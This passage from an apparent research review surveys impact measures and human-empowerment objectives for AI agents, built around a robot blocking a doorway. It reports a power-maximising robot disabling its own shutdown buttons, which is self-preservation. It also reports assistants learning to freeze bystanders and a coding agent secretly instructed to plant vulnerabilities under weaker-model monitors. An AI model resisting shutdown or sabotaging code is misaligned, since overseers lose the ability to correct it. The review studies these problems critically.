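Turner and colleagues (*Conservative Agency*) compared AUP with relative reachability in five worlds, using 30 random auxiliary rewards by default. They used the form of relative reachability with an inaction baseline:

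| Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a pacing human | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a human | Passes | Passes | Passes |

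They thought relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains. In the crate world, five random auxiliary rewards were enough for AUP to pass. The AUP agent in the table planned ahead with a perfect model of its world. A simpler version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test because it compared only the immediate effects of its actions.

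Two of these worlds contain a human, but neither tests whether the agent obstructs the human. Bumping into the human permanently removes them from the board. The pallet test comes closer, since the agent can get in the way of something a human is about to receive. But it checks only whether a penalty gives the agent a reason to interfere, and an agent with no penalty passes.

In similar worlds, the exact version of the future-task agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without a baseline and never did with one. Estimating the bonus with a neural network was less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, which was too large for the exact method, the agent using this estimate caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no bonus.

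*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests AUP in SafeLife, a set of games based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. These games have billions of states. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing cells of certain colours, but not for sparing the fragile green patterns along the way. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

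The experiments used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent one million steps learning Q-values for this reward, followed by 3.9 million steps on the task with the AUP penalty, during which λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The schedule was longer for one of the harder tasks. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

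| SafeLife task | AUP's side effects, compared with PPO | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher than PPO |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, although a simple penalty for any change from the starting state did much better on the second. Setting λ too high made the agent stop moving. AUP performed poorly with more than two auxiliary rewards, and the researchers could not explain why.

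### Choosing the weight

Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be narrow, so lowering λ in fixed steps may skip it and turn an agent that does nothing into an unsafe one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three main limitations of AUP: it offers no principled way to choose λ for a given safety target, it requires optimal Q-values for every auxiliary goal, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do something bad.

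They replace the Q-values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a safe fallback action. After each decision, λ changes according to what happened:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the loss just observed (from 0 to 1), α is the loss rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The agent becomes more cautious after a bad outcome and slightly less cautious after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss after t decisions exceeds α by at most a fixed amount divided by t + 1, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the fallback action never causes a loss and that every other action gets a penalty above zero.

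The method was tested on 300 real software bugs. A coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each bug, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. The scores came from ten reviews by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each with only four random files for context. Always choosing the most thorough fix let through a vulnerability in 55% of cases and solved 29% of the bugs. With a target of 5%, the method let through vulnerabilities in 5.0% of cases but solved only 14.3% of the bugs, not much better than the 12% solved by always choosing the minimal fix.

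Overman and Bayati also compared their method with fixed-λ AUP in a gridworld where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. Over 70 steps in summer, AUP did more harm than their method (88 against 61) and spent longer standing still. In winter, AUP did less harm (19 against 55) but visited only 19 cells, compared with 36. They consider the extra winter harm acceptable given that their agent moved around more. They acknowledge that controlling a long-run average is poorly suited to preventing rare catastrophes, and a robot that blocks a fire exit only during a fire would be an example.

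### A parked robot and a jammed door

Relative reachability gives the robot parked in the doorway the penalty of 0.0125 worked out above, if the baseline has it waiting beside the door. The maximum penalty is 1, and if γ is 1, the robot's penalty is zero. A more detailed model would give a similar penalty. If the robot can return to the baseline state in k steps, it can reach anything it could reach before, at most k steps later, so no state's reachability falls by more than 1 − γᵏ. With one step and the γ of 0.99 that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2018, the limit is 0.01.

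The same holds for AUP. Take two auxiliary goals, one that pays 1 for each step the robot spends beside the door and one that pays 1 for each step in the doorway. The robot is beside the door and γ is 0.9:

| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of staying | Q-value of entering the doorway | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be beside the door | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| Be in the doorway | 8.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 18.1 | | 1.8 |

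Turner and colleagues used a λ of 0.67 in *Conservative Agency*. With that value, the penalty for entering the doorway is 0.67 × 1.8/18.1, or about 0.07, compared with a reward of 1 for delivering the parcel. With their γ of 0.996, the penalty is less than 0.003.

Once the robot is in the doorway, staying there is the same as doing nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives it no penalty for however long it stays. Driving out again adds another penalty of 0.07. AUP therefore gives the robot a small reason to stay, on top of the battery power it saves, and raising λ strengthens that reason.

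Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove in general that AUP penalises easily reversible actions only lightly, which they consider an advantage. Their agent could push crates around and put them back later, while an agent penalised for every change earned less reward. A light penalty is sensible for crates. But reachability and Q-values are both calculated for the best policy the robot could follow, which includes driving away as soon as there is a reason to. The person in the room is affected by the policy the robot actually follows, which they can't choose.

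Adding auxiliary goals about the person doesn't solve this. Suppose one of them gives reward whenever the person is in the kitchen. The Q-value of entering the doorway is calculated as if the robot will pursue this goal from the next step on, in which case the robot would drive straight out again and let the person through. The measured loss is therefore a one-step delay, even if the robot actually stays in the doorway for two hours.

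A method for catching delayed effects partly solves this problem. Krakovna and colleagues and Turner and colleagues both simulate the robot doing nothing for some time after each action and compare the results. If the person has left soup on the stove and can't get to it, a long enough simulation would end with a burnt kitchen, which the robot can't undo, so the penalty would rise. But if the person waits behind the door and walks out afterwards, the simulation ends with nothing the robot can't undo.

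Now suppose the robot jams the door permanently instead. It can no longer reach the two states that previously had reachabilities of 1 and 0.9. The relative reachability penalty rises to 1.9/8, or about 0.24, which is nineteen times the penalty for parking. Under AUP, every auxiliary goal that depends on a working door loses value.

While the door is obstructed, the person can't get out in either case, but the penalty depends on whether the robot can reverse what it did. A more capable robot that could repair the door in a few steps would therefore again receive only a small penalty for jamming it. A robot with remote control of an electronic lock could shut people in all day with almost no penalty, because it could always let them out.

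Overman and Bayati's calibration can't fix this by itself. If someone recorded a loss every time the robot blocked a person, λ would rise, but the penalty it multiplies would still be zero. The case also violates their assumption that the fallback action is harmless, because the robot blocks people by staying put. The method would need another fallback and an overseer that scores whether people can get through.

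### When a robot's own options can stand in for other people's

A robot that protects its own options also protects other people's when both depend on the same thing and the robot can't restore it. Examples include broken lifts, spilled paint and collapsed shelving. The door the robot jams is an example only if the robot has some use for it. If all the robot's auxiliary goals lie in the corridor, it loses nothing by sealing the room, and AUP gives no penalty. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli acknowledge that an agent's distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values.

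The robot must also get around in much the same way as the people it affects. A wheeled robot that drops heavy cargo on a ramp blocks its own route as well as a wheelchair user's, but a robot that can climb stairs loses very little by doing the same.

The substitution fails when the robot is the obstacle or controls it. It also fails when the robot and the people compete for the same space, since the robot may gain options by taking theirs. Turner warns in his thesis that it may be a bad idea for an agent to maximise its own power in an environment it shares with people, because that could prevent them from correcting the agent.

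His model of delayed instructions helps explain why temporary obstruction goes unpenalized. If the robot may later learn that its true goal is to keep the doorway clear, it must remain able to do so, and a robot parked in the doorway can still move away. Until it learns its goal, its behavior is scored only by the average of all the goals it might have. If those goals are random, every state is equally good on average, so blocking the door for two hours does not count against it.

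Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues look beyond the agent's own future abilities and contrast their approach with earlier work on side effects that considers only those abilities. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) judges each action by how it affects the person who needs help and what help it leaves possible afterwards. He also proves that if neither an agent's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to another person, relabelling outcomes as harmful or harmless has no effect on what the agent learns.

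Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can make a difference, and they mention an early proposal that uses a world in which the agent was never deployed as the baseline. The doorway is clear in that world, so the comparison would identify the parked robot as the cause of the obstruction. But a robot that was never deployed can't reach any states or pursue any goals, so the comparison can't be based on the robot's own abilities. It would have to compare what the person can reach with the robot there to what they could reach without it.

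## How can a robot's objective count other people's options?

Relative reachability and AUP give the robot in the doorway almost no penalty because both measure what the robot can still do. Other objectives measure what the people around the robot can do. They represent a person's options as expected rewards, reachable states, influence over what happens next, or attainable goals.

### Sharing in other people's returns

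Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add other people's expected returns to the robot's own reward. The robot doesn't have to know who is nearby or what they want. It has a set of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). One might belong to someone who wants the kitchen and another to someone who wants the stairs. On the step that ends its task, in state s′, the robot receives

α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

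Here r₁ is the robot's ordinary reward, and on every earlier step the robot receives only α₁ × r₁. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the robot's own reward and other people's prospects count, respectively. If either coefficient is 0, the robot ignores what it weights.

Suppose the person in the room wants to go to one of the three places outside, each equally likely. V is 1 for all three places if the robot finishes beside the door and 0 if it finishes in the doorway. Staying in the doorway avoids a movement penalty of 0.01. With α₁ at 1 and γ at 0.9, any α₂ above about 0.011 outweighs that penalty, so the robot moves. This objective works where AUP failed because V measures what the person can get while the robot stays where it finished.

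The average can stay fairly high even when someone with an unusual need suffers a serious loss. A worst-case version instead uses the lowest V(s′) among the value functions with nonzero probability. If the robot blocks only the way to the kitchen, the average falls from 1 to 2/3, but the worst case falls to 0. But the robot's behavior can then depend entirely on one very improbable value function.

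Both versions also reward the robot for making people better off. A loss-only version replaces V(s′) in the average with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the robot's starting state. The robot then loses reward for leaving people worse off than they were at the start but gains none for making them better off.

If the robot can tell people apart, designers can give each person their own caring coefficient, or count only the person with the lowest weighted expected return.

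These formulas assume that other people act only after the robot has finished. The robot gets the bonus when it finishes, so it may put off finishing if it expects a bad one. For people who act at the same time as the robot, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the robot a share of the reward it believes those people receive at each step. This version needs probabilities for other people's reward functions, and it assumes those people follow fixed policies.

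A robot could also estimate other people's values from its own experience. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) describes a robot that imagines swapping places with someone and scores the result with its own value function. It then averages this score with its own prospects, using a "selfishness" weight. The paper suggests the method for harms common to many agents, such as falls and collisions. The method works poorly in the doorway case because a delivery robot has no use for a washroom, so its value function would give little penalty for being shut in a room without one.

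### Counting the states someone can reach

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) reward a robot for how much choice another agent has. Their simplest measure, discrete choice, is the number of states the other agent might be in after n steps. They argue that having many reachable states helps with most goals, but acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed for any particular person.

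Entropic choice also takes account of how likely each state is:

EC = −Σ P(s) × log₂ P(s)

P(s) is the probability that the person is in state s after n steps. Someone equally likely to end up in any of the four places has 2 bits. Someone who stays in the room with probability 0.7 and goes to each of the other places with probability 0.1 has 1.36 bits. Blocking the doorway reduces both values to 0.

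The full state includes the robot's own position, so a robot could raise this score by moving at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore count only the variety that remains once the robot's actions are known.

A robot can learn these quantities by watching, without a simulator or being told anyone's goals. But the probabilities come from what the person usually does, so someone who always sleeps through the afternoon has an entropic choice of 0 then, whether or not a robot blocks the door. Discrete choice has the same problem because it leaves out states that the person's policy never reaches. So neither measure can protect the unused options that Sen's argument is about.

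The version that takes the least computation, immediate choice, is the entropy of the person's next action. It reflects the person's options only if different actions lead to different states, which stops being true when the robot enters the doorway. If the person kept trying all four actions at random, immediate choice would stay at 2 bits even while the robot blocked the door.

Looking only a few steps ahead can even give the robot a reason to block someone. In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' simulations, a short-sighted helper stood in the entrance to a dead end, keeping the other agent from an object it wanted inside. The other agent could reach few states from inside the dead end, so keeping it out preserved its choice.

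### Empowerment, maximum and effective

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. As Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013), it is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what the agent later senses. If the person can sense which state they are in, this is

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the person's action A and the later state S′, which is how many bits of information about the state knowing the action gives you. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities p(a) to the actions.

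*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that when actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. The person therefore has log₂ 4 = 2 bits when the door is clear and log₂ 1 = 0 bits when the robot blocks it. The values are the same for the sleeper, because the maximum is taken over everything they could do, whether or not they are likely to do it.

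Empowerment is a crude measure of delay because it depends on how far ahead the designer looks. If the robot leaves the doorway after ten steps, the person has no influence over where they will be in ten steps, but 2 bits of influence over where they will be in eleven. A designer who looks ten steps ahead would treat the delay as a permanent loss, while one who looks eleven steps ahead would not detect the delay at all.

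In 2017 Salge and Polani proposed giving robots empowerment-based rules in place of Asimov's three laws, and one of the rules was to keep human empowerment high. Calculating the maximum requires knowing every action open to a person and what it would lead to, which is often infeasible in large environments. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead use effective empowerment, the information carried by the actions people actually take while the robot follows its actual policy:

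effective empowerment = E[Σ γᵗ × I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)]

Here aₜ is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later, with nearer states more likely. A neural network can estimate effective empowerment from records of states and human actions. Over a single step without random effects, effective empowerment equals entropic choice. Someone who goes out 30% of the time has 1.36 bits of effective empowerment and 2 bits of maximum empowerment. The sleeper has 0 bits of effective empowerment, so this version also lets the robot park in the doorway.

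Myers and colleagues prove that effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward people obtain over a long enough horizon. The proof assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state can be reached.

People's goals are rarely spread so evenly, because most people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example where this matters. A person has four possible goals and three steps to act. Under one robot policy, the person can attain any of the four goals, and their maximum empowerment is about 3.7 bits. Under the other, all four goals are blocked, but the person has a board of seven switches and can flip one or none at each step. That gives eight outcomes per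 step, or 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. A robot maximising this kind of empowerment would block all the goals and leave the person with the switches.

Effective empowerment would avoid this trap if the person ignored the switches. Another weakness is that it doesn't change when outcomes are shuffled. Suppose a robot controls a lift and makes each button always lead to its own wrong floor. The buttons carry as much information as before about where passengers end up, but nobody reaches the floor they wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that guarantees about a person's power have to start from whether the person can attain their goals.

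### Measuring the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham start there. For each goal g that a person might have, they define a capability C(g), which is 1 if the goal is already attained and 0 if it is out of reach. Otherwise it is γ times the capability expected at the next step. C(g) is therefore the probability that the person would attain g if they tried, discounted for the time it would take. A person's power in bits is

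power = log₂ Σ over goals g of C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) rewards reliability and must be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which gives someone who can choose between two certain outcomes log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, can attain each outcome half the time and has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. With an exponent of 1, both would have 1 bit.

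They also have a more formal reason for choosing an exponent of 2. If one of k outcomes happens at random whatever the person does, this exponent gives a power of −log₂ k, the negative of the log₂ k for someone who can choose freely among them.

In the doorway example, the person has four possible goals: being in the room, in the kitchen, in the washroom or at the stairs. The person is already in the room, so that goal has a capability of 1. Heitzig and Potham discount every step, including the first, so a place one step away has a capability of 0.9. If the robot leaves after ten steps, the person arrives on the eleventh, and the capability is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.314.

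| What the robot does | Capability for each place outside | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits beside the door | 0.9 | 1 + 3 × 0.810 = 3.43 | 1.78 bits |
| Moves aside when asked | 0.81 | 1 + 3 × 0.656 = 2.97 | 1.57 bits |
| Leaves after ten steps | 0.314 | 1 + 3 × 0.098 = 1.30 | 0.37 bits |
| Never leaves | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

Unlike empowerment, this measure falls gradually as the delay grows, and it is the same for the sleeper as for someone who is awake and wants to go out. The calculation assumes that the robot follows a fixed policy, that the person never makes a mistake, and that the four places are the only goals and equally important. It ignores effort, so having to squeeze past the robot does not lower the measure if doing so takes no longer and always works.

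The measure also gives extra weight to the last way out. If something closes the routes to the three places one at a time, the measure falls by 0.39 bits with the first closure, 0.53 with the second and 0.86 with the third. This resembles the majority's view in *Bird v Jones* that closing one route is a lesser wrong than closing them all.

Like the value function, this measure understates the problem of needing the robot's consent. An earlier version of the framework, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), deals with this by assuming that people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't committed to avoiding. A person with that expectation would see no point in asking an uncommitted robot to move, so the robot can raise their power by committing to move when asked. The 2026 version also gives the robot a reason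 to make commitments, though it no longer assumes that people expect the worst.

### One person's last bit

A robot in a shared building affects many people, and adding up their bits would let it shut one person in for the convenience of the rest. Heitzig and Potham combine individual powers in a way that gives most weight to whoever has least:

P = −log₂ Σ over people h of 2^(−ξ × power of h)

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. With ξ at 1, someone with no power adds 1 to the sum, someone with one bit of power adds 0.5, and someone with enormous power adds almost nothing. A larger sum means a lower P.

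Suppose two people have one bit each, meaning each can choose between two goals and be certain of achieving either. Each contributes 0.5, so the sum is 1. If the robot takes away the first person's bit, that person's contribution rises to 1, and the second person's contribution is always above zero. The sum therefore exceeds 1 however much the second person gains, so no benefit to them can justify taking the first person's last binary choice.

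The protection weakens as the number of other people grows. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone starts with one bit, gains to k others can't make up for one person losing their last bit as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, this protects the person against only one other. With two others, the sum starts at 1.5, and the robot can improve on that by taking the first person's bit and giving each of the others more than two bits. To protect someone against a hundred others, ξ has to be at least 6.7.

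The same happens in the doorway example if several people start with 1.78 bits each. If ξ is 1, no gain to two others could make up for shutting one person in. Three others could outweigh the loss if each rose to about 4.2 bits, which is equivalent to choosing freely among 18 goals.

When nobody has very few options left, the formula lets one person's gain offset another's loss. In the 2025 paper's example, taking one option from a person who has many is acceptable if someone with equally many gains two, or if someone with twice as many gains five.

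To account for changes in power over time, the full objective adds up a penalty for low P at each future step and averages over uncertain outcomes, again giving extra weight to bad cases. The robot then chooses actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. Heitzig and Potham avoid having it always take the top-scoring action because the measure will probably leave out something important about power.

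### What the robot has to know about people

None of these objectives requires the robot to know what a person wants at the moment, but all of them need some information about the person:

| Measure | What the robot needs to know |
|---|---|
| Considerate rewards | How likely various value functions are |
| Choice | Where the person tends to go from each state |
| Maximum empowerment | Every action open to the person, and its results |
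| Effective empowerment | Which actions the person takes, and what follows |
| Heitzig and Potham's power | A set of possible goals, and how the person would pursue each |

Mistakes in the robot's model of people affect whom it protects. If the robot leaves a 60-centimetre gap beside it and models everyone as an adult who can walk through, it would calculate 1.78 bits for a wheelchair user who actually has 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their theorem applies to real people only as far as the robot's model of them is accurate. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models that overestimate people's power.

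An accurate model can also give the robot reasons to limit people. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would avoid offering too many options to someone who makes mistakes. With the exponent at 2, the best number of options is about one less than the odds that the person picks the action they want over any single alternative. If someone is seven times as likely to pick the right action as any one alternative, the robot would offer about six options. This may be sensible for an on-screen menu, but the same reasoning could lead a robot to close doors to a person it considers confused. The robot might also mislead people about what others will do, if the false beliefs helped them reach their goals.

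### Which goals to count

Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same problem as counting options, because it depends heavily on how designers divide up the goals. If they list the sink, the fridge and the table as three separate goals, the kitchen counts three times and the robot will protect the route to the kitchen more than the route to the stairs. If no goal lies outside the building, the measure doesn't count people's ability to leave.

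Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen set of goals could distort the measure and that someone could manipulate it. They suggest treating every possible state as a goal, which takes the choice away from the designer. But then every setting of the seven switches is also a goal, so a robot could again make up for a blocked door with options nobody cares about. Someone has to judge which differences between states matter, and it shouldn't be the robot. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot maximising this kind of measure can game the choice of goals.

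### Switching the robot off

A robot that increases people's power has a reason to keep itself running. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button gives the person an extra choice, but using either means losing the robot's help. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently, and leaves the pause button working. It disables the pause button too if it expects people to press it often or thinks its help is worth a great deal. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then leaves the pause button working only if the chance that someone presses it at each step is below about 1 in 11.

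Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that this is undesirable, since the robot resists being switched off only when resisting increases human power by their measure. But the robot makes that calculation itself, using a model that may be wrong about the people who are trying to stop it. It would be safer to keep the off-switch out of the robot's control.

A robot with a working off-switch still blocks the doorway if someone pauses it there, and the measure could even give the robot a reason to disable the switch. Heitzig and Potham propose having the robot assume that it may break down at any step, mainly so that people don't come to depend on it. That assumption would also discourage it from lingering in doorways, where a breakdown would shut someone in.

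### Preserving options or adding to them

Most of these objectives reward a robot for expanding people's options, not just preserving them. A robot that maximises someone's power should fetch keys, unlock doors and clear away furniture, so it may never deliver its parcel. It may also resist people's choices when those choices reduce their own options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their empowerment would have a reason to discourage them.

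A rule against reducing options seems more modest, but it needs a baseline to measure reductions against. The loss-only version of considerate rewards uses the robot's starting state. If the robot starts in the doorway, the person's values are already 0, so the robot loses nothing by staying there. This baseline also brings back the interference incentive from the sushi example.

Heitzig and Potham describe a similar rule that leaves the robot free to pursue another task. The robot may take an action only if people's expected long-term power afterwards is at least what it would be if their present power lasted indefinitely. This forbids a robot beside the door from parking in the doorway permanently. But a robot already parked there may stay, because the person has 0 bits of power now and would still have 0 later. Unless the robot made up for the loss later, the rule would also stop it from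 driving through the doorway, because the person's power drops from 1.78 to 1.57 bits while the robot is in the way. Heitzig and Potham caution that constraints of this kind may leave the robot with no permissible action.

Comparing the person's power with what it would be without the robot avoids some of these problems. A robot parked in the doorway for good reduces the person's power by 1.78 bits wherever it started, and one that leaves after ten steps reduces it by 1.41 bits. The robot has no duty to unlock other doors, because those would be locked without it too. But this comparison would also let the robot abandon people who have come to rely on it. If it has been opening a heavy door for someone for a year and then stops, they are no worse off by this measure than if it had never been there.

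## In simulations, does helping one person restrict another?

In small simulated worlds, helping one person often restricts another. The most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who built Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, earn 1 point for reaching it and then get a new goal elsewhere. Walls and boxes stand in their way. The assistant learns by trial and error, and its reward depends only on the user.

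Some assistants try to maximise the user's effective empowerment without knowing anyone's goal. Others know the user's goal and try to help the user reach it. Each assistant also has one of four levels of capability. The weakest has a body and can push boxes next to it, and a slightly stronger one can also pull them. The third has no body and can move any box on the grid, and the most powerful can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

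Yang and colleagues generated random layouts on 5×5 grids and measured the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode in each. They call it disempowerment if this was lower than when the assistant acted at random. Disempowerment occurred in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and capability.

### How the assistants got in the way

An assistant with a body could stand on the square the bystander was trying to reach. It could also create a bottleneck. In one example, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box to one side, which shut the bystander in a hallway. The user would have been just as free if the assistant had stepped aside instead. The assistant had no reason to pull the box back afterwards, although it could have done so.

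Other assistants restricted the bystander by leaving them trapped. Assistants that could freeze people learned to do so more often during training, although nobody rewarded them for it. A motionless bystander presumably gets in the user's way less, so the user's moves have more influence.

More capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander. In the example layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but restricted the bystander about as much. A push-only assistant may be unable to retrieve a box it has pushed against a wall. An assistant without a body can rearrange the whole grid, but it can't stand in anyone's way. Extra capability gives an assistant more ways to restrict the bystander, but also more ways to help the user without doing so. Its objective determines which it uses, and on the same layouts, assistants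 with different objectives restricted the bystander at very different rates.

A conflict could arise even when the two people didn't want the same thing. Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of one layout by moving the goal and a key that people had to collect first. An assistant maximising the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where it stopped the assistant from pushing the box across.

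### When small losses add up

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment must occur. It concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with the reference assistant. For example, an assistant might take ten more of these actions than the reference assistant would, each lowering the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, for a total loss of at least 2 bits. If its other actions restore at most 1.5 bits, the bystander ends up with less empowerment than under the reference assistant.

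This follows almost directly from the theorem's assumption that the assistant favours such actions. Predicting where those actions will be available is harder. Yang and colleagues point to bottlenecks that the assistant controls, such as a hallway only one person can pass through at a time.

The measure can also miss temporary restrictions, because it totals the bystander's empowerment over an episode. An assistant could shut the bystander in for ten steps, then open up the grid enough afterwards that the total doesn't fall.

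### What the rates depend on

The rates of 27% to 96% depend heavily on the comparison with a random assistant. A random assistant pushes boxes around and will sometimes free a trapped bystander by luck. An assistant that ignores the bystander won't, so it counts as disempowering them, even though they would have been just as trapped with no assistant there. Failing to free them may be unkind, but it isn't obstruction. The comparison can also undercount disempowerment, because a random assistant sometimes blocks or freezes the bystander, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet.

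Any loss above zero counts, so a layout in which the bystander loses a hundredth of a bit counts the same as one in which they are shut in for the whole episode. The layouts are also unusual, because the program that generates them starts with the user boxed in and keeps the bystander's route to their first goal clear. This leaves room for the assistant to help the user and to restrict the bystander. The rates show that the problem arises easily under these conditions, but they don't estimate how often it would arise in a hospital or an office.

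The simulated people follow fixed path-planning rules and never change their behaviour in response to the assistant. Real people might ask it to move, or might shift the box themselves, and either would reduce the loss. They might also start avoiding the hallway, and would then lose the use of it even when the assistant isn't there.

To estimate a person's empowerment, the program picks one action for them, then has everyone move at random and records where the person is three steps later. An advantage over the definition of effective empowerment is that this method counts a door the person could use but never tries. But the assistant also moves at random in these trials, so the method would treat a robot parked in a doorway for two hours as likely to move away within three steps, much as AUP assumes that the robot can always drive away.

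Three steps is also a short time to look ahead. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the effect of looking further, using a helper that maximised another agent's choice. In one gridworld, the helper could hold a door open by standing on a switch. In the dead-end world mentioned earlier, it only had to keep out of the entrance. Helpers that looked far ahead and gave enough weight to later steps held the door open and stayed out of the entrance. Short-sighted helpers left the door shut, and some of them blocked the dead end.

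Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried an older method based on empowerment, with horizons from one to twelve steps. The agent opened the door with horizons of two to five steps and kept the dead end clear with horizons of one or two. Only a horizon of two worked in both worlds, and a designer would have had no obvious way to know that beforehand.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

The simplest remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a short conference abstract by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), reported that multi-agent versions of empowerment let an assistant help one person without harming another. Their longer paper shows that the user benefits less as a result.

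The researchers retrained assistants to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in about half of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. Where it rose, it ended up about 2% above its level with a random assistant. The bystander reached more goals, and the user fewer, than with the assistant that served only the user, and both differences were statistically significant. In the example layout, both people still did better than with a random assistant.

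I would not count the user's loss as a failure in itself, because part of what the user had gained came from restricting the bystander.

Besides letting the user's gains outweigh the bystander's losses, a plain sum requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues expect to be difficult when there are many bystanders.

Taking two people into account is easier when the helper has something to divide between them. In another of Franzmeyer and colleagues' experiments, a helper divided three kinds of supplies between two consumers whose preferences it didn't know. When it divided the supplies at random, about 34% of the consumers' attempts to use what they wanted failed. When it maximised the consumers' choice, 7% to 8% failed, about the same as for a helper trained on their actual preferences.

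### One key for two people

An agent can also be considerate with very little loss to itself. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested their considerate rewards in Craft-World, a gridworld in which agents collect wood and a hammer and take them to a factory to make a box. The factory needs a key, and there is only one. If an agent finishes its task and leaves with the key, the other agents can't finish theirs.

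In one experiment, two agents work at the same time. Each loses 1 point per step, and the other agent loses a further 100 if it can't finish. The considerate agent's behaviour depends on its caring coefficient, the weight it gives to the other agent's reward:

| Caring coefficient | What the considerate agent does | Its own reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
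| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key loses the considerate agent one point and saves the other agent 90, so a coefficient of just over 1/90 is enough to make it return the key. With a coefficient above 1, the considerate agent gives up 8 points so that the other can gain 8, which changes who waits but not their combined score. High coefficients were wasteful when the agents worked one after the other, because the considerate agent carried extra wood to the factory for its successor, even though the successor could have fetched it at least as easily.

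The result is encouraging for robots that hold lifts or stand in doorways, where moving usually takes little effort and matters a lot to whoever is waiting. But the considerate agent had the other agent's reward function, and the other agent followed a fixed plan that included waiting for the key. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't try to show how a robot would get realistic information about what people want.

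### Who gets left out

With more people, a small caring coefficient can protect most of them and still exclude someone. In another gridworld, five people may later need the key to a mail room, and the agent chooses where to leave the key. The nearest place is a room that only two people can enter. Four can enter a second room further away, and all five can use a common area further still. With a coefficient of 1, the agent leaves the key in the nearest room. It uses the second room at 5 and the common area only at 25.

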